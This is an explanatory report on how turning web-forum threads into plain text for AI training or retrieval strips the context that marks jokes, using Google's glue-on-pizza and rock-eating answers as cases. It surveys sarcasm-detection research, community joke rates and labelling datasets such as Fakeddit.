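# Losing community context and irony markers when web forums become training or retrieval text

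## What a forum post loses when it becomes plain text

Web forums are sites where people post questions, answers, stories and jokes, and others reply and vote. Reddit, one of the largest, is divided into named communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. AI developers use forum text both to train language models and as evidence for a model to read while it answers a question. The second use is now common. 404 Media reported in 2026 on Cornell research in which AI research agents cited user-generated sites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, in roughly half of all queries.

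Before a forum page is used for training or retrieval, a program usually reduces it to plain text. *Flattening* here means doing this without keeping the page's community name, votes, reply structure, author or labels. Most of what is lost is metadata, meaning information about a text that is not part of its wording. On a forum, much of the evidence that someone was joking is in the metadata, and without it a joke and a sincere answer can look the same.

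### The glue answer

In mid-May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to users across the United States. A language model writes these short answers, which appear above the ordinary search results. On 22 May a screenshot of the answer to "cheese not sticking to pizza" began to spread. Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews* transcribes the answer, which first gave two sensible possible causes, too much sauce or too much cheese. It then suggested mixing the cheese into the sauce, letting the pizza cool, and adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

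The glue suggestion came from a Reddit comment that a user called fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. It recommended "mixing about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue in with the sauce" (Elmer's is an American school glue), and said this would stop the sliding and "add a little unique flavor". The screenshot shows a score of 8 (upvotes minus downvotes, as Reddit displays it), and 80 Level's *People Are Baffled by Google's AI Unhinged Pizza Advice* gives the same figure. The comment was posted under an ordinary request for help. Landymore, in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, reports that the request was titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily" and that the top comment read "Too much sauce, bro."

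The comment was posted in r/Pizza, according to Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter who discussed the case on the Search Engine podcast episode *How much glue should you put in your pizza?* (2024). She also recalled that people laughed at it in the replies. The commenter, fucksmith, has not confirmed that it was a joke. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* reports that fucksmith did not respond to questions, and Fortune (2024) called the comment "seemingly a joke post". Still, the username, the remark about flavor and the laughter all suggest that it was a joke.

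Anyone who opened the thread saw a plain answer at the top and, elsewhere, a glue recipe from someone called fucksmith with people laughing underneath, while the Overview presented glue as one tip among several. The rewriting also removed the line about flavor, which was the best clue in the wording that the recipe was a joke. Landymore complained that the right answer had been in the thread all along, but the Overview did list too much sauce as a cause. It didn't show that readers had put one comment first and laughed at the other. An older list of search results would have shown the thread's title and the name Reddit before any advice. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes how users once chose what to read and whom to trust but now get a single prose answer above everything else.

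Knowing the community name would not have prevented this. People on r/Pizza ask about pizza and mostly get real answers, so the forum would have passed a filter that removed every *joke community*, meaning a forum whose rules or customs make insincere posts the norm. A pipeline that gave cooking forums more weight on cooking questions would have rated the comment higher. The comment's rank and replies were better evidence. Its score is harder to interpret, since 8 is low for Reddit as a whole but may be respectable in an obscure thread. The Daily Dot describes how visitors filled the comment chain once the screenshot spread, so the thread's metadata today differs from what it was before the answer became famous.

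### The rocks answer

In the same weeks, Google gave a similarly flawed answer that drew on The Onion, a satirical newspaper, rather than a forum. Asked "how many rocks should i eat", it credited geologists at UC Berkeley with the advice to eat "at least one small rock per day" for the minerals and vitamins (quoted in Gruber, 2024). It added that some people advise against pebbles because they can get stuck in the large intestine, which made the answer read like balanced health advice. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traces the recommendation to a 2021 headline.

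But the page Google listed as a source belonged to ResFrac, a company that makes geological software. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reposted the article's opening because the photograph in it showed one of the company's advisers. Apart from a note ResFrac added in May 2024, the repost's text does not mention The Onion, though the link to the full article identified the source. People had removed the satire label three years before Google's system used the page. A list of known satire sites would have missed the page, just as a list of joke communities would have missed the glue comment.

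The glue and rocks answers both really appeared, and Google acknowledges them in *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the episode. In the same post, Google reports a very large number of faked screenshots and says that a widely shared one about leaving dogs in hot cars never came from its system.

### What a thread carries

Forum readers use more signals than those two cases show. The following are the main ones on Reddit, and most have counterparts on other forums.

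| Signal | What it is | What a reader may take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Community name and rules | The subreddit, its stated topic and what its moderators allow | Whether people there normally mean what they post |
| Score | Upvotes minus downvotes, as displayed | Whether other readers liked the post, for whatever reason |
| Thread position | Depth in the reply tree, rank on the page, how early the comment came | What the comment responds to, and how many people had the chance to judge it |
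| Date | When the author posted | Whether the advice may be out of date |
| Author | Username and posting history | Whether this person tends to joke, or knows the subject |
| Flair | A short label on a post or a username, such as "Humor" or "Electrician" | The kind of post, or the author's claimed expertise |
| Tone tag | A short mark that the author adds to show intent, such as "/s" for sarcasm | That the author did not mean the words literally |
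| Replies | Laughter, corrections, people playing along | How the community understood the comment |

Suppose someone in a subreddit for fern owners asks, "Why are my fern's tips going brown?" and gets four comments.

| Place in thread | Author | Score | Posted after | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, ranked first | mossy_kate, flair "Nursery worker" | 212 | 20 minutes | Dry air. Stand the pot on a tray of wet pebbles. |
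| Answer, ranked second | tinpot | 64 | 1 hour | Paint the tips green. /s |
| Answer, ranked third | leafblower9 | 7 | 9 hours | Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better. |
| Reply to leafblower9 | dr_spore | 31 | 10 hours | Mine will only drink diet. |

After flattening, the page might read like this:

> Why are my fern's tips going brown? Dry air. Stand the pot on a tray of wet pebbles. Paint the tips green. Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better. Mine will only drink diet.

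Pebbles, paint and cola now have equal standing. Flattening distorts the last reply most. On the page, dr_spore was playing along with leafblower9, and a reader would have taken the reply as a sign that the cola was a joke. In the flattened text, the same five words seem to come from a second fern owner who has tried cola and found it works, so they become evidence for the claim instead of against it.

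Simple text extraction keeps the tone tag "/s" because the commenter types it into the comment itself, but here a later cleaning step deleted it as stray punctuation. The other signals are lost unless someone deliberately saves them, and much then depends on linearization, the rule for writing out a branching thread as one sequence of text.

### Two routes into an answer

Forum text can reach an AI answer through pretraining or retrieval, and its missing context is much easier to restore during retrieval.

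A very large set of numbers, called parameters, determines what text a language model produces. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large text collection. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. If the collection contains the glue comment in flattened form, the adjustment makes glue a little more likely after a question about sliding cheese, just as a sincere comment would. The finished model's parameters hold the combined effect of all the documents rather than a separate record of each, and nothing in them marks which small part of that effect came from fucksmith's comment.

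In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search component finds passages that seem relevant to a question, a program puts them in the model's prompt (the text the model reads before it responds) along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named the method, presented it as having an advantage over knowledge held in parameters because people can inspect and revise the passages. It also showed that swapping the document store updated the system's knowledge. According to *Retro-li* (2024), that store held 100-word passages from a single December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Cutting an encyclopedia into short passages does little to obscure its tone, because nearly all of it is serious, but a passage cut from a forum thread may leave out the reply that showed it was a joke.

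When retrieval goes wrong because a passage has lost its context, the problem is fairly easy to fix. If the system has kept the page's address and the page still exists, an engineer can retrieve the community name, score and replies and put them in the prompt next to the passage. The engineer can also drop the page from the index. Either change takes effect with the next question. To fix the problem in pretraining, someone would have to find the affected documents, recover their context from an archive that may not have saved it, and train the model again. *Retro-li* calls updating knowledge "difficult at best and virtually impossible at worst" when it exists only in the parameters. Developers regularly change how a model answers by training it further, so the quotation is too strong as a description of behavior, but further training on other material does not identify which of the original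 documents were jokes.

Early coverage of the glue answer tended to blame training. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* tied it to the annual fee that Google had agreed to pay for Reddit's data, and Landymore did the same. Google's account points to retrieval instead, because AI Overviews draw on top-ranked web pages as well as a model. In June, Roytburg's (2024) *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* relayed a report by The Verge that asking how much glue to put on pizza still produced the glue advice, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. That article was only weeks old, so AI Overviews had almost certainly retrieved it, which supports Google's account. The system had also repeated its original mistake by using a news story about the joke as a source for the advice.

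The distinction between training and retrieval may not stay this clear. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains an add-on memory made of parameters on what a model does when it has retrieved evidence to read, so that the model can later answer without retrieving anything. The aim is to save storage and computing costs. If the retrieved evidence included a joke that had lost its irony markers, the joke could pass into the parameters. Fixing the error would then require retraining instead of deleting a page.

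### Sincerity and accuracy

Whether a post was a joke and whether it is false are separate questions. The first is about *sincerity*, whether the author meant what they wrote, and the second is about *accuracy*, whether the claim is true. A signal can be good evidence about one and nearly useless for the other.

The glue comment shows that an insincere comment can contain a literally true claim (glue holds cheese in place) within advice that nobody should follow. Notopoulos tested the claim by stirring an eighth of a cup of white school glue into about half a cup of sauce, baking the pizza and eating a few bites. She reported on Search Engine that the cheese was "not going anywhere". Her test is weak evidence about glue, because she made only one pizza and had no glueless one for comparison. The rocks article was both insincere and false, while "Too much sauce, bro" was, as far as anyone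 can tell, sincere and right.

Forums also have plenty of people who are sincere but wrong. Someone who repeats a common myth in a serious community adds no tone tag, and may get no laughter and a good score. Even a perfect sarcasm detector would not flag the comment. Anyone who builds a pipeline therefore has to decide which problem each signal is meant to solve, and then test it against that problem.

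The usual test in this area measures accuracy. *TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, on which people often hold false beliefs that a model may repeat. The questions are meant to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that are likely given the text a model learned from.

A wrong answer on TruthfulQA does not prove that the model learned the falsehood from its training text. 437 of the questions were tested on a model while they were being written, and TruthfulQA acknowledges that this procedure may exploit other weaknesses too. The test is also limited for forum data because many of its falsehoods are things that people believe and would post in earnest. A developer could therefore remove every joke from a training collection and see little change in the score. A model that repeats a joke as advice, such as a recommendation to use glue, could also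 score well on the test.

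## What community names and joke labels say about sincerity

Scientists answer science questions on the subreddit r/askscience, and *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of its rules: "memes or jokes are not allowed". On r/shittyaskscience, people compete to give terrible answers. The Daily Dot reports that an Irish user called PotatoMusicBinge started it in September 2011, after collecting downvotes for bad comments on r/askscience. When someone on r/shittyaskscience asked whether humanity would evolve wings if we regularly threw large numbers of people out of a plane, another user thought it more likely "that humanity would evolve to be really bouncy". Readers who know which subreddit that answer came from can tell it is a joke.

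People see a community's name and rules before they post, so both affect who joins and what they write. Moderators later delete what breaks the rules, and r/AskHistorians relies heavily on this. *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020) lists the subreddit's rules, including "Serious On-Topic Comments Only: No Jokes, Anecdotes, Clutter, or other Digressions". The moderators gave Gilbert the full log of a popular 2017 thread, including everything they had removed. Only two top-level comments remained visible, a statement of the rules and an answer, both by moderators. The deleted comments included jokes about the women in the photographs under discussion. A reader of the moderated page can assume that nearly all of it is serious, but a crawler that saved the page before the moderators removed the jokes would have kept them.

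On r/TheOnion, people share headlines from the satirical newspaper, such as one about a man who shrinks his carbon footprint by taking reusable bags when he fills up his car. According to Know Your Meme's *Not The Onion* (2017), r/nottheonion opened in October 2008 for bizarre news stories that look like satire but are real. Flattening that removes the community name does a lot of damage here, because members of both communities choose absurd headlines and the name may be the only sign of whether a headline is true or invented.

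A pipeline has to match community names exactly. Users often name a new community by adding to an existing one's name. In *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, Hessel, Tan and Lee (2016) built a taxonomy of these additions from 975 million Reddit posts and comments. Searching for "shitty" would find several joke communities at once, including r/ShittyAdvice, r/ShittyTechSupport and r/AskAShittyDoctor, which The Daily Dot also mentions. But searching for "onion" would group r/nottheonion's true stories with satire.

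### How much communities differ

Park and colleagues measured how much the two science forums differ in sarcasm. They had GPT-4 judge which of two comments was more sarcastic, trained a smaller model on those judgments, and used it to score comments from 13 subreddits. Comments on r/shittyaskscience were mostly sarcastic and comments on r/askscience mostly serious.

The study also compared how the same people wrote in different forums. Users who commented in both science forums were more sarcastic on r/shittyaskscience by 0.29 on the study's scale. For users who commented in both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks, two investing forums, the difference was only 0.04. An author's posting history is therefore a poor substitute for the community name, because someone who answers carefully in one forum may talk nonsense in another. The scores are approximate. Agreement among the people who labeled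 comments to check the models averaged a kappa of 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Communities also differ in what they reward. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, and asked GPT-4o for up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. They grouped similar answers into 72 categories for 2022, 49 of which appeared in at most a quarter of the subreddits. For example, many forums welcome guidance, but r/depression has a rule against offering clinical advice, and the model did not find guidance among the values there.

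A thread's wording can help identify the community it came from. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) tested whether models could tell which of eight subreddits, or a mixed group of others, a thread came from. Their best model kept 854 words and replaced the rest with their parts of speech. It classified 86.5% of threads correctly, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% when it was given one user's comments from a subreddit instead of a whole thread. Every thread had at least 100 comments, and none of the eight subreddits was a joke community, so the study offers little evidence about how well a model could spot a single joke answer that has lost its source.

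### Fakeddit and the subreddit as a label

Researchers can label posts without reading them by giving every post in a subreddit the same label. *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) did this with 1,063,106 posts from 22 subreddits, assigning each subreddit one of six categories. Posts from r/TheOnion were labeled "Satire/Parody", posts from r/nottheonion "True", and posts from r/propagandaposters "Misleading Content".

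Nakamura and colleagues relied on moderators to remove posts that didn't belong, and they discarded posts with a score below 1. They then read ten random posts from each subreddit and dropped the subreddit if any of the ten strayed from its theme. Two of the researchers also labeled 150 posts by hand, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.54. This shows that people find the six categories hard to apply, but it doesn't measure the share of posts with a wrong label.

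The categories also mix sincerity with accuracy. Someone who shares an old poster on r/propagandaposters is usually showing it as a piece of history, not trying to mislead anyone. People on r/fakehistoryporn give photographs false historical captions as a joke, but Fakeddit puts the subreddit under "False Connection". A developer who removed Fakeddit's satire category to get rid of jokes would keep all of those captions.

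These problems carry over when other researchers reuse the labels. In *WISE*, Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025) trained models to separate 10,000 satirical titles from 10,000 examples of "fake news", all from Fakeddit. The best model was right 87.58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But half of the "fake news" came from Fakeddit's "Manipulated Content" category, which consists entirely of comments on r/photoshopbattles. *WISE* counts these posts as intentionally deceptive, although people there edit a picture that another user has posted and share the result for fun.

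Fakeddit's classifiers reached 76.8% accuracy on the six categories using only a post's title, and 85.9% using the title and image together. The classifier that used both still mislabeled 32.8% of the satire. For example, it labeled "nascar race stops to wait for family of ducks to pass" as true. Nakamura and colleagues had collected comments, scores and usernames but did not use them in the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how much that context would have helped.

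Each post's correct label in this test is its subreddit's category, so a program that had kept the subreddit name would score 100%. A classifier is useful only when the name is missing, and 85.9% probably overstates how well it would do then. The training and test data include posts from the same subreddits, so a model can learn the habits of particular communities instead of how to recognize satire. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) reduces this risk in a similar task. It divides 14 satire websites among the training, validation and test sets, with each site in only one set, so the test used satire from sites that were not in the training data.

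### Tone tags, Poe's law and flair

Authors can also mark a joke themselves. According to Poe's law, an internet adage that grew out of a remark by Nathan Poe on a Christian forum in 2005, some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for the real thing unless it carries a clear sign of humor. Tone tags such as "/s" provide that sign. The "/s" imitates the code that closes a section of a web page, as if the writer were ending a passage of sarcasm.

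Most sarcasm carries no such mark. For *iSarcasm* (2019), researchers asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and got 1,236 responses. None of the tweets in the dataset contained #sarcasm, #sarcastic or similar hashtags. Reddit's habits may differ, but many jokes there are probably unmarked too. According to *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017), many users don't know about "/s" or don't bother with it, and some add it only when the sarcasm would not otherwise be obvious.

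When commenters leave out the "/s" tag because a joke is obvious, it is often obvious from the community or the comment above, and flattening removes that context. Hardly anyone on r/shittyaskscience needs a tag, so a pipeline that relied on "/s" would probably miss most of the jokes in the place where they are most common.

A sarcasm label can also appear in a sincere post. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) gives the example "I wish there was a #sarcasm font", which is a sincere remark about sarcasm. *With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P* (2018) compares less explicit clues to irony on Twitter and Reddit. Emojis and emoticons were the most frequent on Twitter, while Reddit users relied more on exclamations, metaphors and tag questions (such as "isn't it?"). Simple text extraction keeps these clues, but sincere writers use them too.

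Post flair such as "Humor" or "Satire" can be direct evidence that a post isn't sincere, though it doesn't describe the replies. User flair usually concerns something other than sincerity. On r/AskHistorians, people who want flair must link to earlier comments that demonstrate their expertise, and moderators review them. This flair is good evidence that someone knows the subject, but it adds little about whether they are joking, since the rules forbid jokes anyway. A pipeline should therefore save both the wording of the flair and the name of the community.

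### Building a table of joke rates

A developer who has kept community names can estimate how often people joke in each one, which takes about an afternoon per community.

1. Choose a period, and draw a random sample from the same data that the pipeline will use. Highly upvoted posts are not a fair sample. Sample posts and comments separately, because people may respond sincerely to a satirical headline.
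2. Show each item to at least two people with the whole thread visible, including the community name, flair and replies. Park and colleagues told their labelers to judge as a Reddit user would, in the context of the post.
3. Ask whether the author meant the text literally. Allow "partly" and "can't tell" as answers. Goyal and colleagues quote a comment on r/Android that opens with a joke and continues "Jokes aside i love the Pixel 6 design".
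4. Record how often the labelers agreed before they discuss the difficult cases, and decide in advance how to count "partly".
5. Report the share of jokes with an interval, the sample size and the dates.

Suppose the labelers find 3 jokes in 50 comments from the fern forum. The observed rate is 6%, but 50 comments is a small sample. The usual textbook interval runs from about −1% to 13%, and a negative joke rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

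(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 jokes in 50 comments, the formula gives an interval of about 2% to 16%. For 30 in 500, the rate is still 6%, but the interval narrows to about 4% to 8%. Even if none of the ten posts in Fakeddit's check strayed from the theme, the interval would run from 0% to about 28%, so the check could not rule out a substantial share of off-theme posts.

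With invented counts, a finished table might look like this:

| Community | Items | Jokes in sample | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern forum | Comments | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Mock-science forum | Comments | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Satirical headlines forum | Posts | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Satirical headlines forum | Comments | 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |

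The interval covers only the luck of the sample. It doesn't cover mistakes by the labelers, and in practice the labelers will sometimes disagree.

Each forum's joke rate is a starting estimate that other evidence can change. Suppose one style of deadpan advice is five times as common in jokes as in sincere comments. In the fern forum, the odds of a joke start at 6 to 94. Multiplying by five gives 30 to 94, a probability of about 24%, which is enough to justify a warning. In the mock-science forum, the odds start at 92 to 8 and rise to 460 to 8, a probability of about 98%.

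### Where the table fails

Knowing that a forum has few jokes doesn't show which comments are jokes. In a million comments from the fern forum, a 6% joke rate means about 60,000 jokes, with an interval from roughly 20,000 to 160,000. The glue comment on r/Pizza was probably a joke in a forum where most people are sincere. Jokes in such forums can also be rewarded. Goyal and colleagues found humor among the rewarded qualities in all 80 subreddits in 2016, and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. Their model labeled 6,785 of the 16,000 comments as humorous. That isn't a joke rate, because the sample contains only highly upvoted comments and a funny comment can be sincere, but it suggests that removing joke communities would leave a lot of humor behind.

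Joke communities also contain sincere answers. When someone on r/shittyaskscience asked for the speed of time, a user correctly replied that it was about one second per second. A developer who drops the whole mock-science forum also loses the 8% of comments that were sincere. That loss may be acceptable for a model that needs reliable science. Dropping comments on satirical headlines is harder to justify, because three quarters of that sample was sincere.

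Rates also go out of date. r/AskHistorians opened in August 2011 with few rules, and its moderators began adding more after a rush of new members in March 2012, so a thread from its first months may not meet the standard that Gilbert describes. Park and colleagues found that approval of humor in r/republican and r/democrats rose steeply around the 2020 US election and then declined until 2023. In 2021 some members of r/wallstreetbets left to start a more serious forum, and the original became more humorous. These findings come from predicted votes rather than counts of jokes, but a community that rewards humor more probably gets more of it. A single rate for r/wallstreetbets would average over that change, so a developer with posts from before and after 2021 should sample the two periods separately.

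## Detecting sarcasm with and without context

When a pipeline has kept only a comment's wording, a developer can still try to tell from the words whether the author was joking. The closest research is on sarcasm detection. Most of it uses "sarcasm" and "irony" interchangeably to mean saying something other than what one means, often the opposite. This covers only some of the jokes on a forum. The glue comment, for example, gives absurd advice in a serious tone, and its author was probably not hinting at an opposite meaning. But researchers have measured sarcasm more than other kinds of insincerity, and several experiments compare the same people or the same program with and without the thread.

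### How often people need the thread

For *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) asked three undergraduates to mark the ironic sentences in 3,020 comments from six subreddits about politics, religion and technology. The labelers first saw each comment alone. If they couldn't decide, they recorded a guess and then asked for context, such as the thread or the linked article. They asked for context on 30% of comments on average, ranging from 12% for one labeler to 56% for another.

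Context often changed the labelers' minds. One labeler asked for it on 354 comments and, after seeing it, no longer judged 86 of them ironic. All three labelers asked for it on a comment that began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz", about the Republican senator Ted Cruz. The comment was in r/conservative, which suggested that the praise was sincere, but its author had repeatedly mocked Cruz in earlier comments, and all three labelers decided that it was ironic.

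The odds that a labeler had asked for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one labeler called ironic as for other comments. Wallace and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word counts and punctuation, and its strongest clues included exclamation marks, "yeah" and "shocked". The odds that it misclassified a comment were about 2.6 times as high when a labeler had asked for context, after adjusting for whether the comment was ironic. The classifier never received the thread, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have done better with one.

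The accuracy of any program that lacks context is also limited because people can write exactly the same words sincerely and ironically. Suppose that 70% of the comments in a collection that say only "Great idea!" are sincere and the rest are ironic. A program given only those words can't tell the sincere comments from the ironic ones, so its expected accuracy on them is at most 70%. A better model helps only when the wording contains clues that a weaker one missed.

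### Turning "/s" into a label

Labeling comments by hand is slow. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* explains how Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli used the "/s" tag instead to build the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus:

1. They took Reddit comments from January 2009 to April 2017.
2. They kept a comment only if its author had used "/s" in the same month or earlier, and so knew the convention.
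3. They dropped comments that contained web addresses or unusual characters. They also dropped everything below a sarcastic comment in the reply tree, because people often join in with sarcasm of their own and leave it untagged.
4. They labeled a comment sarcastic if it ended in "/s" and not sarcastic otherwise.

The resulting corpus has 533 million comments, with about 1.3 million (0.25%) labeled sarcastic. Khodak and colleagues read 500 comments with each label, along with their threads, and found that 1% of the "sarcastic" comments and 2% of the "not sarcastic" ones were mislabeled.

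Although the second error rate is small, it means that untagged sarcasm outnumbers tagged sarcasm by about eight to one. Kolchinski and Potts (2018) calculate in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* that the tag marks about 11% of the sarcasm in the corpus. That estimate depends on ten mislabeled comments, and the 95% Wilson interval for that count gives a range of about 6% to 19% for the tagged share. The share is probably even lower on Reddit as a whole, because everyone in the corpus had used the tag before. In a sample from July 2014, fewer than 1% of Reddit authors used it.

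Anyone who tests a detector on this corpus has to hide the tag, since the detector could otherwise just search for it. This makes the test a good imitation of flattening, because the detector gets a joke without the mark its author added, as a language model would in a cleaned training document. The imitation is imperfect because people often leave obvious sarcasm untagged, so it is scarce among the labeled examples.

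People also struggle to detect sarcasm when the tag is gone. *iSarcasm* re-examines an older Twitter dataset whose creators had removed hashtags such as #sarcasm before showing the tweets to labelers. The labelers rated 58% of the tweets that had carried such a hashtag as not sarcastic. Some of those tweets may have used the hashtag in a sentence about sarcasm, but the loss is still high for deleting one word.

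One of the Reddit corpus's own tests is to pick the sarcastic comment from two replies to the same comment, so guessing scores 50%. A classifier that counted words and pairs of words scored 75.8%. Five people, who could read the whole thread, averaged 81.6% on a sample of 100 pairs, and their majority vote scored 92%. Khodak and colleagues also considered a comment's length and score as clues and concluded that neither was particularly informative.

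The classifier treated "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" as strong signs of sarcasm, and "lol" and "lmao" as signs that a comment was not sarcastic. A detector that has learned to rely on such words has little evidence to use when classifying deadpan advice about glue.

### What authors meant and what readers saw

Whether a post is sincere depends on the author's intention, which the "/s" tag records. Hired labelers record their own reading of the post, and readers often get the author's intention wrong.

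*iSarcasm* directly compares Twitter users' labels for their own tweets with other people's judgments. The users supplied sarcastic tweets they had written, explained why each was sarcastic and rewrote it without the sarcasm. Three other people then judged each of the 459 tweets in the test set, and a majority vote determined their combined judgment.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
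|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). They took 111 tweets as sarcastic, but 50 of those (45%) were not meant that way.

Researchers usually summarize such results with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are sarcastic, here 61 of 111, or 55%. *Recall* is the share of sarcastic items that were flagged, here 61 of 87, or 70%. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The readers' F1 was 0.616, or 61.6 on the 100-point scale that most of the studies below use.

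The best of seven detectors scored only 36.4 on the same tweets. It caught 79% of the sarcastic ones, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. The same detector had scored 87.4 on an older dataset labeled by hashtag. Some of the drop may be due to the small size of *iSarcasm*, which has fewer than 800 sarcastic tweets. But the drop suggests that sarcasm with a hashtag is easier to recognize than sarcasm that people don't mark, which a pipeline would also have to find.

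Sarcasm detection also depends on who is reading. *iSarcasm* cites a study in which Indian linguists relabeled tweets that Americans had already labeled. Labelers of different nationalities disagreed more often than those of the same nationality. A developer who hires people to judge a forum's jokes should look for people who know the forum.

### What each kind of context adds

*Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and Carman, 2016) described the use of information beyond the text itself as a recent trend. Experiments from that period used much weaker programs than today's language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The differences between the scores are still useful because they show how adding context affected performance on the same task.

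**Community and thread topic.** In *Sparse, Contextually Informed Models for Irony Detection*, Wallace, Choe and Charniak (2015) trained a classifier on comments from two pairs of opposed subreddits, one political and one religious. The classifier could use combinations of a comment's content and its subreddit, such as a mention of Obamacare in the conservative subreddit. These combinations can matter because the same phrase may be mocking in one forum and sincere in another. For example, the classifier learned that "god" suggested irony in the atheism subreddit and "professor" suggested it in the Christianity subreddit.

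Using only the words and punctuation of political comments, the classifier had an average recall of 28.8% and a precision of 12.9%. Recall rose by 3.6 percentage points, with no loss of precision, when the classifier could combine the subreddit with phrases from the comment and thread and with whether the sentence sounded positive. Adding only the positive or negative tone raised recall just as much but lowered precision by 0.8 points, so the gain from knowing the community was small. The experiment tested whether the community changes how a phrase should be read. It was unlikely to show how much a forum's name helps when one forum is mostly jokes and another mostly serious, because about 5% or 6% of sentences were ironic in each pair of subreddits and none of the four was a joke community.

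**Author history.** Kolchinski and Potts used the Reddit corpus to test two ways of giving a neural network information about a comment's author. The first supplied the number of sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments the author had in the training data. The second gave each author a list of 15 numbers, which the network adjusted during training and could use to represent that person's style. The scores below average the F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments.

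| Test data | Share sarcastic | Text only | With author's counts | With learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics, balanced | 50% | 74.3 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| r/politics, natural mix | 3.06% | 58.7 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| r/AskReddit, balanced | 50% | 64.3 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| r/AskReddit, natural mix | 0.53% | 56.9 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| All subreddits, balanced | 50% | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 |

Within a single subreddit, the simple counts helped most. For example, the text-only network gave the comment "lol woops!" a 78% chance of being sarcastic. Adding the author's record lowered this to 36%, and the comment was not sarcastic. But across the whole corpus, the counts didn't help. One likely reason is that people joke in some communities and not in others, as Park and colleagues found on the two science forums, so a total across all of them is less informative about any one comment. The counts may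 also partly measure who types "/s", since the tag determines the label.

How much context helps also depends on how well the program analyzes the text. *CASCADE* (2018), an earlier system, scored 77 on the balanced corpus with information about authors and forums, and 66 without it. But Kolchinski and Potts scored 74.8 from the text alone with a different network, so better analysis of the comment itself could close much of that 11-point gap.

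In *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context*, Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2018) gave a neural network both a comment and the one it replied to. Adding the earlier comment raised the F1 score for sarcasm from 74.6 to 76.7 on 50,000 Reddit comments, half of them sarcastic, and from 70.2 to 73.7 on a smaller set of debate forum posts that readers had labeled.

These gains came from a network with separate parts for reading the two comments. When Ghosh and colleagues joined the comments into one text, the same kind of network did worse than with no context, scoring 73.4 on Reddit and 66.8 on the debate posts. They suggest that mixing the comments too early blurs the clash between a sarcastic reply and the comment it answers. A simpler network did benefit from joined text on Reddit, but the result is still a reason for a pipeline to mark clearly where one comment ends and the next begins.

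The reply after a comment can also help. On a subset of the debate posts, F1 rose from 80.7 to 83.1 with the reply and to 83.9 with the preceding post. That test had only 276 posts, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, the result fits the fern example, where dr_spore's answer was the best evidence that the cola was a joke.

Adding the preceding post didn't help when Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on Reddit and tested it on the debate posts. It scored 63.7 without the preceding post and 62.3 with it, both well below its score after training on far fewer debate posts. The two datasets covered different topics, and their labels came from authors on Reddit but from readers in the debate forums.

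In *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task*, Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan (2020) describe a competition they designed to measure how much the preceding conversation helps in detecting sarcasm. Teams trained on the same 4,400 Reddit comments and 5,000 tweets, each with at least two earlier messages, and were tested on 1,800 new examples from each site. Half of the examples were sarcastic.

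The winning team scored 83.4 on Reddit, and the runner-up scored 75.0. The winner used the thread but also created extra training examples from unlabeled conversations, so the thread alone doesn't explain its lead. The team reported almost no gain from going back more than three messages.

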